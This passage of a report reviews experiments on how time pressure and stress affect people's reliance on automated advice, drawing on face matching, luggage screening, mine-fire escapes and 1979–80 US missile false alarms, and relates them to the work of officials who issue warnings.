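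This evidence is limited because each participant saw only two wrong verdicts at each speed, and an earlier version of the experiment produced no statistically significant effect. Hua and colleagues think the faces in that version were too easy for the software to help much.

People comparing two faces have good reason to rely more on software when they have two seconds than when they have ten. Suppose they would be right 80 per cent of the time after ten seconds and 65 per cent after two, while the software is right 92 per cent of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. When the two disagree, the software is right in 74 per cent of cases after ten seconds and 86 per cent after two. Greater reliance under time pressure is therefore a bias only if it exceeds what people's loss of accuracy justifies.

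In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) measured how often people followed poor advice. In their larger experiment, 316 people who had signed up through an online platform chose medicines for imaginary aliens by working through a list of logical rules. Some had no timer, while others saw one showing a recommended time of 60 seconds per puzzle. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 per cent of the time, and a wrong one the remaining 20 per cent.

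When the recommendation appeared with the puzzle, the timer raised the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that people followed from 41 to 59 per cent. When it appeared only after they had given their own answer, the share rose from 36 to 44 per cent, which is weaker evidence of an effect. Yet the AI was also most useful under time pressure. The timer lowered the accuracy score from 0.66 to 0.51 for people without AI, but only from 0.77 to 0.74 for people who saw the recommendation with the puzzle, even though it led them to make more automation-bias errors.

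A smaller experiment by the same researchers, with 159 people, found no significant rise in over-reliance. Each participant alternated between shifts with and without the timer, and those who had worked with it kept working quickly after it disappeared. This made the two kinds of shift harder to compare. It also suggests that hurried practice can change how people work when they have plenty of time.

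Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, used a task that resembles approval. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject software's proposal for which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. Those with 12 seconds caught fewer of the software's errors, according to Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*.

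Salatino and colleagues asked 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to play drone operators deciding whether to attack, with 15 or 4 seconds for each decision. In some rounds, an AI made a recommendation after they had studied the scenario. The type of scenario clearly influenced how often they attacked, but AI support and the time limit did not. Participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions when they had AI support, and also when they had only 4 seconds.

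*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint about what appears to be the same task, found that the AI made participants more likely to follow wrong recommendations, but that time pressure did not increase this effect. Some of the recommendations were obviously wrong, which may explain why people could reject them quickly. A sample as small as the one in Brussels could also miss a moderate effect. In the hardest scenarios, there was no physical fact to check. According to the supplement, the researchers chose scenarios in which at least one of five officers would have attacked.

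For *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect a luggage X-ray. Having less time lowered accuracy when people worked without software and when the software gave its advice before the inspection. It did not lower accuracy when the advice came after the inspection.

Later papers draw opposite conclusions from this study. Rosbach and colleagues cite it as evidence that time pressure can reduce reliance, while Salatino and colleagues emphasise that participants agreed with many wrong recommendations. The accuracy results can't show which interpretation is right, because accuracy falls both when people follow wrong advice and when they ignore correct advice.

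*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) recorded how thoroughly people searched X-ray images. Participants had to uncover each image with a mouse, and in half of the trials they had an aid that was right 85 per cent of the time. Those given 5 seconds uncovered less of the images without a target than those given 10 seconds. Time pressure also raised the risk of missing a dangerous item, even with the aid. An official who has time to examine only what the software has marked runs a similar risk of missing a hazard.

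### Why the results conflict

The experiments applied time pressure to different parts of the decision, as the table shows.

| Experiment | Time allowed | When the advice came | Effect of less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | 10-second countdown or none | With the image | More weight on advice; no more right-to-wrong reversals |
| Hua and colleagues | Faces visible for 2, 5 or 10 seconds | After a first answer | More reliance |
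| Swaroop and colleagues, larger experiment | 60-second target or none | With the puzzle | More poor advice followed |
| Swaroop and colleagues, larger experiment | 60-second target, then 20 seconds to revise, or none | After a first answer | Small, uncertain rise in poor advice followed |
| Tatasciore and Loft | 25 or 12 seconds | As a proposal to accept or reject | Fewer software errors caught |
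| Rieger and Manzey | 9 or 4.5 seconds | Before or after inspection | Lower accuracy only when advice came before |
| *Split-Second Decisions* | Low or high time pressure | During the decision | No rise in wrong advice followed |

When people have less time to look at the evidence, their own view is weaker and the software's answer becomes more attractive. Having less time to reconsider can instead make them rely on the software less. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and colleagues in which people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Cutting the time they had to revise their answer usually reduced their reliance on the AI, presumably because keeping an answer is quicker than changing it. Cutting the time they had to look at the problem initially had no consistent effect on reliance.

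The same distinction applies to an official who has one minute to approve an alert. If the software shows its conclusion immediately and the official spends the minute opening the sensor data, they may accept the conclusion because they have nothing to compare it with. If the official has watched the data for an hour and a contradictory reading arrives at the last moment, the greater danger may be that they ignore the reading.

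It also matters whether people can check the advice in the time they have. In the alien puzzles, the AI showed the intermediate step behind its recommendation, so participants could verify it. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, the faces had already disappeared, so people could compare the software's verdict only with their memory. An Australian Army paper, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, found that image-recognition AI did not significantly influence decisions to shoot in simple situations where people felt confident in what they saw and had little need for advice.

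Incentives may explain some of the remaining differences, although none of these experiments isolated them. Swaroop and colleagues paid each participant $7 and offered $3 more to the best performer in each group. A participant who wanted to finish many puzzles could sensibly accept some bad advice to save time. The drone operators made imaginary decisions about killing people, which may have made them think harder about each one. Officials also have reputations to protect. Some may follow the software so that they can blame it, and others may delay because they will have to sign the warning.

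### Experience and training

Experienced people generally rely less on automated advice about their own work. Rosbach and colleagues sorted their experts into four bands, from under 5 years' experience to over 15. Reliance on the AI, measured from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.06 with each step up. The difference between the lowest and highest bands would be about 0.18, which is substantial compared with the average of 0.51, but only two participants were in the lowest band. They cite an earlier study by Dreiseitl and Binder, which found that less experienced doctors were more likely to change a diagnosis when software disagreed with it.

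Experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, but they didn't necessarily use it better. The result doesn't separate right advice from wrong, so some of their independence may have been a failure to accept correct advice. Confidence is also a poor guide to how well people use advice. Experts who felt more confident while working alone relied slightly less on the AI, but those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. An official who confidently approves an alert may therefore just be following the software.

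A comparison of military cadets with the public offers stronger evidence that some groups are better than others at rejecting wrong advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

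On the easier images, where people could check the advice, the public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9 per cent of all trials, including those with correct advice, and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Among trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were about 18 per cent for the public and 8 per cent for the cadets, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores. The researchers did not compare the 7-second and 10-second limits, so the experiment shows that the two groups differed under time pressure, but not how the time pressure affected them.

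Kahn and colleagues cautiously suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the cadets' advantage. Another possible reason is that the cadets were better at the task. They identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified only 52 per cent, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by accepting advice. The difference between the groups remained after the adjustment for practice scores, but five practice images give only a rough measure of skill. Familiarity with AI may also have contributed, because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar.

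The cadets paid more attention than the public to how reliable the source was said to be. They changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when the researchers described it as extensively tested, compared with 4.6 per cent when they described it as still undergoing tests. The public changed almost the same share of answers under both descriptions. Paying attention to such a description is useful only if it is true. In the experiment it gave no guidance, because chance determined whether the advice was right.

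Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure probably overstates under-reliance. The advice should have been correct in about half of the trials, so people would have rejected roughly nine-tenths of the correct advice they received. The count presumably includes trials in which a participant's first answer was already right, so they had nothing to change.

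Years of experience alone may not make people better at a task that gives them little feedback. Hua and colleagues note that professionals who match faces at work can perform no better than beginners, although highly trained facial examiners do perform better. Officials who approve missile alerts also get little feedback, because they have almost no real cases to learn from.

### Which remedies work

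The most direct remedy is to make people look at the evidence before they see the software's answer. Swaroop and colleagues found less over-reliance with this method under time pressure, and Rieger and Manzey found that it protected accuracy. The Pittsburgh forecaster does something similar when he completes his own analysis before opening the AI forecast.

Answering before seeing the advice takes longer, and people sometimes lose the benefit of good advice. In a study by Swaroop and colleagues, participants under time pressure took an average of 55 seconds per puzzle when they answered first and 41 seconds when they saw the advice first, with about the same accuracy. A 14-second delay could use up the whole lead time of an earthquake alert, though it would hardly matter for a river flood.

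Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested three versions of delayed advice from software that was right 92.5 per cent of the time. In one experiment, participants could ask to see the software's answer. In another, they could ask for a score showing how similar the two faces were. In the third, they answered first and saw the software's answer only if it differed from theirs.

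People who answered before seeing the software's advice were less likely to follow it when it contradicted them, so they accepted less wrong advice but also rejected more correct advice. They were more confident when they rejected wrong advice but less confident when they accepted correct advice. Showing similarity scores on request also reduced reliance, whereas people who requested a plain verdict tended to follow it more. None of the three methods significantly changed overall accuracy.

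The table of 200 readings shows how that can happen. Suppose delayed advice makes the official a third less likely to switch, whether the software is right or wrong. The official then accepts 6 wrong answers instead of 9, but only 10 right ones instead of 15, so the official's right answers fall from 156 to 154. Delay is worthwhile only if the mistakes it prevents matter more than the corrections it also prevents, which depends on the hazard and on how often the software is wrong.

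In Kokje and colleagues' first experiment, the faces stayed on the screen until the participant answered, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same balance holds under time pressure. Delaying the advice may be more valuable when time is short, because people are otherwise more tempted to skip their own inspection.

A service could also adapt the method to the person. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who followed a lot of poor advice in the first half of the experiment usually did so in the second half too. When these people faced hard puzzles under time pressure, delaying the advice raised their accuracy from 55 to 70 per cent. The delay only slowed the other participants. This analysis was exploratory, and the result needs a new test before a service designs a warning desk around it. Personality questionnaires did not reliably identify the people who relied too much on advice.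 A drill with a few deliberate software errors would be a more direct way to find them.

Explaining the software's advice has a less consistent record. Kokje and colleagues describe studies in which explanations improved performance, others in which they made no difference, and some in which they increased over-reliance. An explanation can make wrong advice more persuasive, especially if it takes longer to check than to read. A warning official would probably find a link to readings from neighbouring stations more useful than a paragraph explaining the software's high confidence.

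### How far these tasks are from a warning centre

None of these experiments tested officials issuing public warnings. The forecasters in NOAA's testbed came closer to real warning work, but those trials did not isolate how a time limit affects how much people rely on automated advice. The laboratory results show how people can misuse advice, but they don't give an error rate that a warning service could apply to its own staff.

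In most of the experiments, a shorter time limit affected only the person. The facial-recognition software, for example, was just as accurate when people saw the faces for two seconds as when they saw them for ten. Earthquake software, however, has less evidence in the first seconds, and its early estimates may change considerably. Relying more on software because time is short is easier to defend when the lack of time doesn't make the software less accurate too.

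Software errors were also much more frequent in the experiments than they would be in many warning centres. Even the accurate facial-recognition software was wrong about once in 13 pairs, whereas JMA cancelled one public earthquake warning in 19 years. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors when software is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The laboratory rates could therefore understate the danger with a system that has been right for years, but overstate it for tornadoes, because forecasters regularly see false alarms.

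Most participants in the laboratory tasks worked alone, with only the information on the screen. An official may have colleagues, a telephone and a second network of instruments, so the tasks leave out the independent evidence that makes a human check most useful. They impose time limits, such as a ten-second timer, but leave out interruptions, night shifts, fear and responsibility for evacuating a city.

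Face-matching experiments also score decisions differently. Each answer is right or wrong, and a false match and a missed match usually count equally. In the earlier example of a rare hazard, an alarm had only a 9 per cent chance of being real, but issuing a warning was still the better choice. A laboratory would count ten out of eleven of those warnings as errors caused by automation bias. To measure automation bias in its staff, a warning service first has to decide what probability justifies a warning, then test whether staff act on alarms above that threshold and hold back those below it.

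## What stress does to judgement in real emergencies

A countdown in a laboratory can hurry people without frightening them, but an official in a real emergency may be hurried, frightened, overloaded and tired at once. People tend to call this whole mixture stress. Experiments show that stress changes how people think, but its measured effects on their choices are small and don't always make judgement worse. In three American mine fires that researchers studied closely, some of the most damaging mistakes came before anyone was afraid.

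### Stress, time pressure, workload and fatigue

Suppose a forecaster overlooks a tornado at 4 a.m. on a busy night and blames stress. Four different conditions could be responsible:

- Acute stress is a short-lived bodily and mental response to a threat or demand that seems to exceed the person's means of coping.
- Time pressure is a shortage of time for the task. People can work against a tight deadline and stay calm.
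- Workload is how much a task demands of someone, such as the number of storms to watch.
- Fatigue is the loss of capacity that follows long work or too little sleep. It can outlast the emergency, because only rest cures it.

An agency needs to know whether its forecasters are overloaded or tired. Adding a second forecaster would halve the number of storms each has to watch, but would do little for someone who had been awake for 20 hours.

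Acute stress also depends on the person. In *Judgment and decision making under stress*, a 2003 review for emergency managers, Kowalski-Trakofler, Vaught and Scharf point out that people react to the demands they perceive. A flood that alarms a new official may seem routine to one who has handled ten.

*Acute Stress Impacts Executive‐Social Function* describes two systems through which the body responds to stress. One acts within seconds, releasing noradrenaline and related hormones, while a slower one releases cortisol. Dreyer, Stephen and colleagues (2022) note in *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* that researchers generally expect cortisol to peak about 20 minutes after a stressful experience ends. By then a tornado forecaster will usually have sent the warning or missed the chance to, while an official facing a slow flood may still have the main decision to make.

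### How researchers create stress

Dreyer and colleagues' own experiment illustrates the method. They randomly assigned 80 students to a stressful session or a calm one. The stressed group had ten minutes to prepare a speech describing their own death, then delivered it under a bright lamp to a camera and two judges. Next they counted down from 2,043 in steps of 17, starting again after each mistake. Finally they held an arm in near-freezing water for up to two minutes. The calm group wrote about their day, read aloud from a magazine, counted up in fives and put an arm in warm water. The researchers measured cortisol in the students' saliva and compared the decisions the two groups made afterwards.

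Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but the students' stress differs from an official's. The speech and the cold water have nothing to do with the decisions that follow, so any attention the students still give them is wasted. A flood official is stressed by the same rising water they have to make decisions about. Researchers also can't ethically put people in real danger, and Kowalski-Trakofler and colleagues doubt that minor stress in a laboratory is the same kind of experience as a threat to life.

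### Narrower attention

Cue utilisation theory is a long-standing theory that people under stress take in fewer cues, or pieces of evidence. *Human information processing under stress* reviews the theory and applies it to commanders at disasters. At first people drop irrelevant cues, which may help them. As stress grows they drop relevant ones too, so an official might watch one river gauge and neglect the others.

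After a US Navy cruiser, the Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, four behavioural scientists told a US congressional committee that stress narrows attention and makes judgement less competent, although they had no data for the second claim. Kowalski-Trakofler and colleagues consider this view too simple. Much of the support for the claim about attention comes from experiments on time pressure, and other studies contradict it.

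In an experiment by Dörner and Pfeifer, 40 people played a computer game about fighting forest fires for five hours, and half of them heard a disturbing noise as they played. The two groups did equally well overall. People who heard the noise concentrated on the general outline of the problem and made fewer mistakes in setting priorities, while those in quiet analysed it in more depth and controlled their firefighting better. Noise is a mild stressor, but the result suggests that stress may help with one part of a job and hurt another. For example, it might help a forecaster decide which of three rivers needs a warning first, but make it harder to draw the boundary of a tornado warning, which takes detailed work.

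A larger body of evidence is also hard to reconcile with a simple narrowing of attention. *The Effects of Acute Stress on Core Executive Functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016), a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of many experiments, found that stress made people worse at ignoring irrelevant information. If attention had simply narrowed, they should have become better at it. Attention may instead go to whatever is most striking, so a ringing telephone could distract an official from a less noticeable but important gauge.

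That finding is disputed. Dang (2017), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, argued that several tasks in the meta-analysis were in the wrong category. One was forward span, in which people repeat a list in order. Dang would count it as a test of memory. Shields (2017), in *Response*, replied that the categories followed earlier research and that Dang's alternative had little support.

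Officials may focus on a single dam, as in Valencia in 2024, because it looks like the worst threat, so concentrating on one danger isn't proof of stress.

### Weaker working memory

Shields and colleagues found that stress weakened working memory, the ability to hold a small amount of information in mind and use it. An official might need to remember the last two gauge readings, when the next rain band will arrive and which mayors have already had a call. They also found that stress reduced cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between tasks or rules, which an official needs when an alarm that looked false begins to look real.

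Stress improved one ability, stopping an automatic response. This might help an official hold back a hasty warning, but the tasks in these experiments were much simpler than that. A written log of readings and calls is a more dependable precaution and takes only seconds.

### Fewer options considered

In an experiment by Keinan and colleagues, described by Kowalski-Trakofler and colleagues, people solved problems either under stress or without it. Those under stress tended to answer before considering all the alternatives, and looked through them in a less orderly way.

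An official can often only warn, wait or check, so the greater danger is probably settling on an explanation too early. A sudden jump at a river gauge might mean a flood, a faulty instrument or a branch caught against the sensor, and an official who thinks only of the faulty instrument has no reason to do more than call a technician.

People under time pressure can also wait too long to act. Kerstholt asked participants to monitor a simulated athlete's fitness and prevent a collapse. They could treat the athlete or pay for more information, and some apparent declines were false alarms. As time pressure rose, participants worked faster but kept the same strategy. They waited until the athlete's condition had worsened and then asked for more information, when treating the athlete would have been more efficient. The athlete collapsed significantly more often under high time pressure. The experiment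 tested time pressure, not stress, but an official who keeps asking for one more reading makes the same mistake.

### From deliberate choice to habit

Early research described in *Stress and Decision Making* (Porcelli and Delgado, 2017) suggests that stress pushes decisions towards habit. Habits are quick and use little working memory, so this helps whenever the usual response is the right one. A forecaster who has issued many tornado warnings will have some useful habits, but an operator who is used to silencing false alarms may silence a real one under stress.

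Researchers have also asked whether stressed people take more risks. Starcke and Brand's 2016 meta-analysis covered 32 experiments with 1,829 participants, and Dreyer and colleagues report its main figures. Here, d is the difference between the stressed and unstressed groups' averages, divided by the usual spread among people. The last column expresses d as a probability, assuming a bell-shaped spread in both groups.

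| Type of experiment | d | Chance that a random stressed person takes more risk than a random unstressed one |
|---|---|---|
| Taking risks loses out overall | 0.26 | 57% |
| Other decision tasks | 0.01 | 50% |
| Stress from a social or mental challenge, such as a speech | 0.19 | 55% |
| Mainly physical stress, such as cold water | 0.09 | 53% |

Stress therefore increased risk-taking only slightly, and only where taking risks was a poor strategy. *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* gives two possible explanations. Stress may make people give more weight to large immediate rewards than to possible losses, or it may lead them to choose unsystematically, without considering every option.

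Newer experiments don't settle the matter. Dreyer and colleagues used a card game in which two of the four decks offer big wins but lose money in the long run. Stressed students whose cortisol rose a lot chose less riskily than both stressed students whose cortisol rose only a little and students who weren't stressed. In *Making decisions immediately post-stress*, a brain-imaging study, people also took fewer risks after stress. But the safe option always won, while the risky one required choosing among different odds, so people may have preferred the safe option because it took less thought.

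These results can't predict whether a stressed official would warn too readily or too late, because the card game has a choice that the researchers know is risky, whereas sending a warning and waiting both carry risks when a flood may be coming.

The small differences in the table give a rough idea of the scale of stress's effect. In the earlier example of a slow flood, the official stopped 90 per cent of false alarms and wrongly blocked 5 per cent of real ones. The human check would still be worth making unless the official blocked more than about 43 per cent of real alarms, or about 19 per cent if stress also halved the share of false alarms stopped. Either rise would be much larger than the differences in the table suggest. On these invented figures, stress alone is a poor reason to remove the check for a slow hazard.

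### What miners did when the alarm was real

Kowalski-Trakofler and colleagues wrote for emergency managers but collected no data on them. Much of their evidence from real emergencies comes from coal miners studied by researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. For *Behavioral and Organizational Dimensions of Underground Mine Fires* (2000), Vaught, Brnich and colleagues interviewed 48 miners who had escaped in eight groups from fires at three mines, two in 1988 and one in 1990. The miners described everything that happened from the first sign of trouble until they reached safety, then answered questions about their main decisions.

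The dispatcher at the Adelaide mine had the job most like a warning official's. He watched a carbon monoxide monitor while directing the mine's traffic. At 9:08 one evening in March 1988, a sensor reached 10.5 parts per million and dropped back almost at once. Seconds later it reached 11.5 and dropped again. The dispatcher took this for a false alarm and kept working.

The dispatcher had good reason to distrust the monitor. Technicians had attached new sensors to bolts in the mine roof, where passing electric locomotives set off false alarms. After they corrected this, defective wiring caused more false alarms. The manufacturer had run classes for supervisors and maintenance staff, but not for the dispatcher.

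When readings later climbed past 20, he sent someone to look and got confirmation of the fire five or six minutes later. One miner remembered his crew being ordered to leave at about 10:55, roughly an hour and three-quarters after the first alarm. Before then, a supply boss arriving for the next shift had heard the beeping and told the staff to start calling the crews whether or not they were sure there was a fire.

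This was under-reliance, but nothing in the dispatcher's account suggests that he was frightened when he dismissed the first alarm. He had learned from experience to ignore the monitor. Evacuating the mine for every alarm would have been impractical, but a check after the first one would have taken one person a few minutes.

People at the other two mines also began with a harmless explanation. At Brownfield, the man inspecting the mine smelled smoke and thought of a bad roller on the conveyor belt, then of a welder at work. He reported the fire only after seeing flames. At Cokedale, a locomotive driver thought an electrical switch had burned out, because that had happened before. Their guesses were reasonable, since 65 per cent of the 214 miners in a separate survey said they saw or smelled smoke at work at least once a month.

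The warning didn't always convince miners that they were in danger. Two Brownfield miners assumed it was a drill because a federal inspector was visiting. One Adelaide crew shut down its equipment as usual and collected its belongings. Vaught and colleagues found that most miners treated the situation as serious only when they met something they couldn't explain, usually thick smoke.

Some of the warnings also gave very little information. On two sections at Brownfield, the men who answered the telephone hung up before the caller could tell them where the fire was. On a third, a foreman asked where it was and used the answer to choose his way out. Vaught and colleagues thought hanging up was perhaps the worst decision one of the crews made in terms of stress. It saved a minute or two at most, and the crew then had to walk through smoke without knowing how far it went. Mallett, Vaught and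 Brnich (1993), in *Sociotechnical communication in an underground mine fire*, had already concluded from interviews after a mine fire that a few fairly simple design principles could have improved the warning system.

Military teams in a study by Serfaty and Entin kept up their performance when they had only a third of the usual time. They did so by sending commanders information they expected to be useful, without waiting to be asked. Staff at a flood centre could likewise phone the official about an alarming reading before anyone requests it.

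### Once the smoke was thick

Stress was much more obvious later in the escapes. At Brownfield, an inspector left a struggling miner behind because he believed his own breathing set was about to fail. He had forgotten he was carrying a spare under his arm. A mechanic said he had known the way out but forgot it. Another man walked past a door he was looking for and found it there the next day.

The narrowed attention and weaker working memory seen in the laboratory could explain these lapses, but so could the conditions. The men could hardly see, the air hurt to breathe and the apparatus was unfamiliar. Although several spoke of panic, Vaught and colleagues found no point in any account where a miner stopped assessing the situation and trying to get out. The mechanic and a foreman went back into the smoke for the man left behind, and he survived.

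Expert knowledge sometimes made matters worse. The Brownfield miners knew that separate air passages should stop smoke in one from reaching the others. When they found smoke in all of them, some concluded that the whole mine was burning, and a few considered giving up. Their reasoning would have been sound if the mine had been working as designed, but someone had left a door open near the fire, which changed the airflow.

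Training helped most where it resembled the emergency. The Brownfield miners had taken classes on their breathing sets, but few had ever worn one. They found it hard to draw enough air and impossible to talk. Many therefore took out the mouthpiece, which could have killed them if the air had contained much carbon monoxide. At Adelaide, a miner who had served on a rescue team was the first in his crew to recognise the smell of burning rubber, and he helped the others put on their sets.

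Kowalski-Trakofler and colleagues also describe a training study in which small groups put on breathing sets and walked about 270 metres through harmless theatrical smoke in a limestone mine. Miners with more experience or training reported less stress. Lower stress doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions, and these miners may have differed from the others in other ways.

### What survivors can and can't remember

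The interviews reveal what people thought the signs meant, which no sensor can record. But the researchers could interview only those who got out. In December 1984, 27 miners died in a fire at the Wilberg mine in Utah, and investigators had to reconstruct their escape attempt from where the bodies lay. If the dead made different decisions from the survivors, researchers who study only survivors will miss the difference. They may also mistake survivors' luck for good judgement.

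People can remember the same moment differently. One Adelaide miner recalled telling two colleagues plainly that there was a fire, but they remembered him saying that he didn't know what was wrong, only that everyone was going out. Stress may have contributed. Research suggests that it can strongly affect memory, though *The Effects of Acute Stress on Episodic Memory* (Shields, Sazma and colleagues, 2017) notes that the findings are inconsistent. Whatever the cause, an inquiry into a late warning should trust the times in telephone and computer logs more than anyone's recollection of them.

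Knowing the outcome also distorts how others judge a decision. To avoid this, researchers turned one crew's escape into an exercise that reveals events step by step and gives only the information the crew could have had at each point. In *Decision Making During A Simulated Mine Fire Escape*, Cole, Vaught and colleagues tested an 18-page version with 134 miners. A warning service could build similar exercises from its own past alarms, both true and false.

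### When experience can replace analysis

The psychologist Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model, based on studies of firefighters and soldiers, explains how experts can decide well without comparing a list of options. Pfeifer and Merlo summarise the model in *The Decisive Moment* (2011). A fire commander notices cues and recognises a familiar kind of fire. The commander then thinks of one course of action from experience and imagines carrying it out. If it seems likely to work, the commander does it, and otherwise adapts it or moves on to the next idea.

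Pfeifer and Merlo see the same process in the landing of US Airways Flight 1549 on the Hudson River in 2009. After geese disabled both engines, the captain considered returning to LaGuardia and then landing at Teterboro, rejecting each in turn before he chose the river. All 155 people on board survived.

If Klein is right, considering fewer options under stress may do an expert little harm, since the first idea is usually good. Pfeifer and Merlo also cite research in which more experienced military leaders asked for less information before deciding. This saves time in a familiar situation, but it could be dangerous in an unfamiliar one that looks routine. An expert can also recognise the wrong pattern, as the Brownfield inspector did.

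Pfeifer, a New York fire chief, was in the lobby of the World Trade Center's North Tower at 9:59 a.m. on 11 September 2001 when he heard a roar like collapses he had heard before. He and the people around him moved to shelter at once. He didn't know that the South Tower had fallen, but he reasoned that he could no longer command from the lobby and ordered his firefighters out of the building. His experience let him interpret the sound, but nobody there had foreseen that the towers would fall, because no previous fire resembled this one.

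Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of intuition, later agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must be regular enough for the cues to predict what happens next, and the expert must have had plenty of practice with prompt feedback. An expert's confidence does not reliably show whether these conditions hold.

Tornado forecasters meet the conditions fairly well. They often learn within hours of a warning whether there was damage, although a tornado in empty country may go unreported. Officials who approve missile alerts do not meet the conditions. Flood officials are somewhere in between, because they have many wet days to learn from but see perhaps one catastrophic flood in a career.

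People can also learn the wrong lesson about a rare event from frequent feedback. The Adelaide dispatcher had plenty of practice with the monitor, and he was right to ignore it on nearly every shift. But he could not learn from false alarms how the readings would look at the start of a real fire.

Realistic drills can supply some of the missing practice. A missile official could handle dozens of simulated alarms a year, including attacks, sensor faults and contradictory messages. But the drills' designers have to guess what an attack would look like, so officials who do well in the drills may become confident about patterns that a real attack doesn't follow.

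### Measuring the people who issue warnings

Miners in smoke and students with an arm in cold water are in very different situations from someone working at a warning desk. The forecasters in NOAA's testbed were in a more similar one, but the workload ratings that James and colleagues collected from them measure how demanding the work was, not acute stress. A forecaster can find a demanding session exhilarating, and nobody outside the trial was relying on these forecasts for protection.

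Researchers could use eye tracking to test directly whether forecasters look at fewer screens as a storm worsens, but it would not show whether the neglected screens held anything useful. Heart rate could show when a forecaster became more aroused, but it also rises with movement and coffee. Neither measure can show that a decision got worse, so researchers would also have to count missed tornadoes and false alarms.

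Kowalski-Trakofler and colleagues recommend testing decision software with people under stress, then checking the results by observing and interviewing staff after real events. Researchers could test forecasters using recorded storms of similar difficulty. In a random half of the storms, the forecasters would also face contradictory spotter reports, calls from anxious mayors and a manager standing behind them. If their warnings were worse in those storms, the researchers could remove the pressures one at a time to find out which mattered most.

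## False warnings of missile attack

The officers who watch for missiles get plenty of practice with false alarms but none with a real attack. Between January 1979 and June 1980, US commanders held 147 conferences, about one every four days, to assess detections that might have threatened North America. None of the detections turned out to be an attack. The officers were in much the same position as the mine dispatcher who had learned to ignore his monitor, but a mistake by them could have started a nuclear war.

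### From a rocket's heat to an attack assessment

A missile warning goes first to military commanders, who have to judge whether an attack has begun. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes how the American system detected missiles. Infrared satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor soon after launch and compared it with that of earlier Soviet launches. Other things on the ground and in the atmosphere can look similar, so radars then tracked the missile. Because heat and radar echoes are different physical effects, one disturbance is unlikely to imitate both.

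Waiting for the older long-range radars to confirm a satellite warning would use up about half of an intercontinental missile's flight, which lasts about 30 minutes. Satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning and those radars about 15, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a history based on declassified documents. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast might leave only three to seven minutes in all.

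The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian centre in Colorado, collected and analysed the data. It passed its analysis to three other command posts, including the Pentagon's and that of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and one type of submarine-watching radar also sent their data directly to all four posts. An officer at Strategic Air Command could therefore compare NORAD's analysis with readings that had not passed through NORAD's computers.

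If something looked wrong, the duty officers held a missile display conference. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had called one by October 1980.

Even the middle level left little time to think. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom told Brzezinski that day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), that one of three west coast radars had reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile. The radar had actually detected part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. The call made Odom "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's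 *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

### The test attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Software for testing the computers had fed a simulated attack into the live display. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that the staff could not tell at once that it was false because it had the features of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missile silos.

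Officers compared the display with data from the satellites and radars, which were working normally, and judged the attack false because these showed no launches. According to a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed discrepancies in under 60 seconds, and the threat assessment conference reached its judgement in under six minutes. Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him on board.

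Brown was defending his own department's system, and other accounts differ from his. A National Security Archive headline puts the number of missiles at 1,400 and says NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. That is hard to reconcile with the absence of a missile attack conference. Kimball (2019) writes that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown wrote that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force.

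Investigators never fully explained the failure. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander reported that they could not reproduce it and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it (Hartinger, 1980).

### The faulty chip of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. The staff called NORAD, which had detected nothing, but within two minutes of the first reading the duty controller had sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

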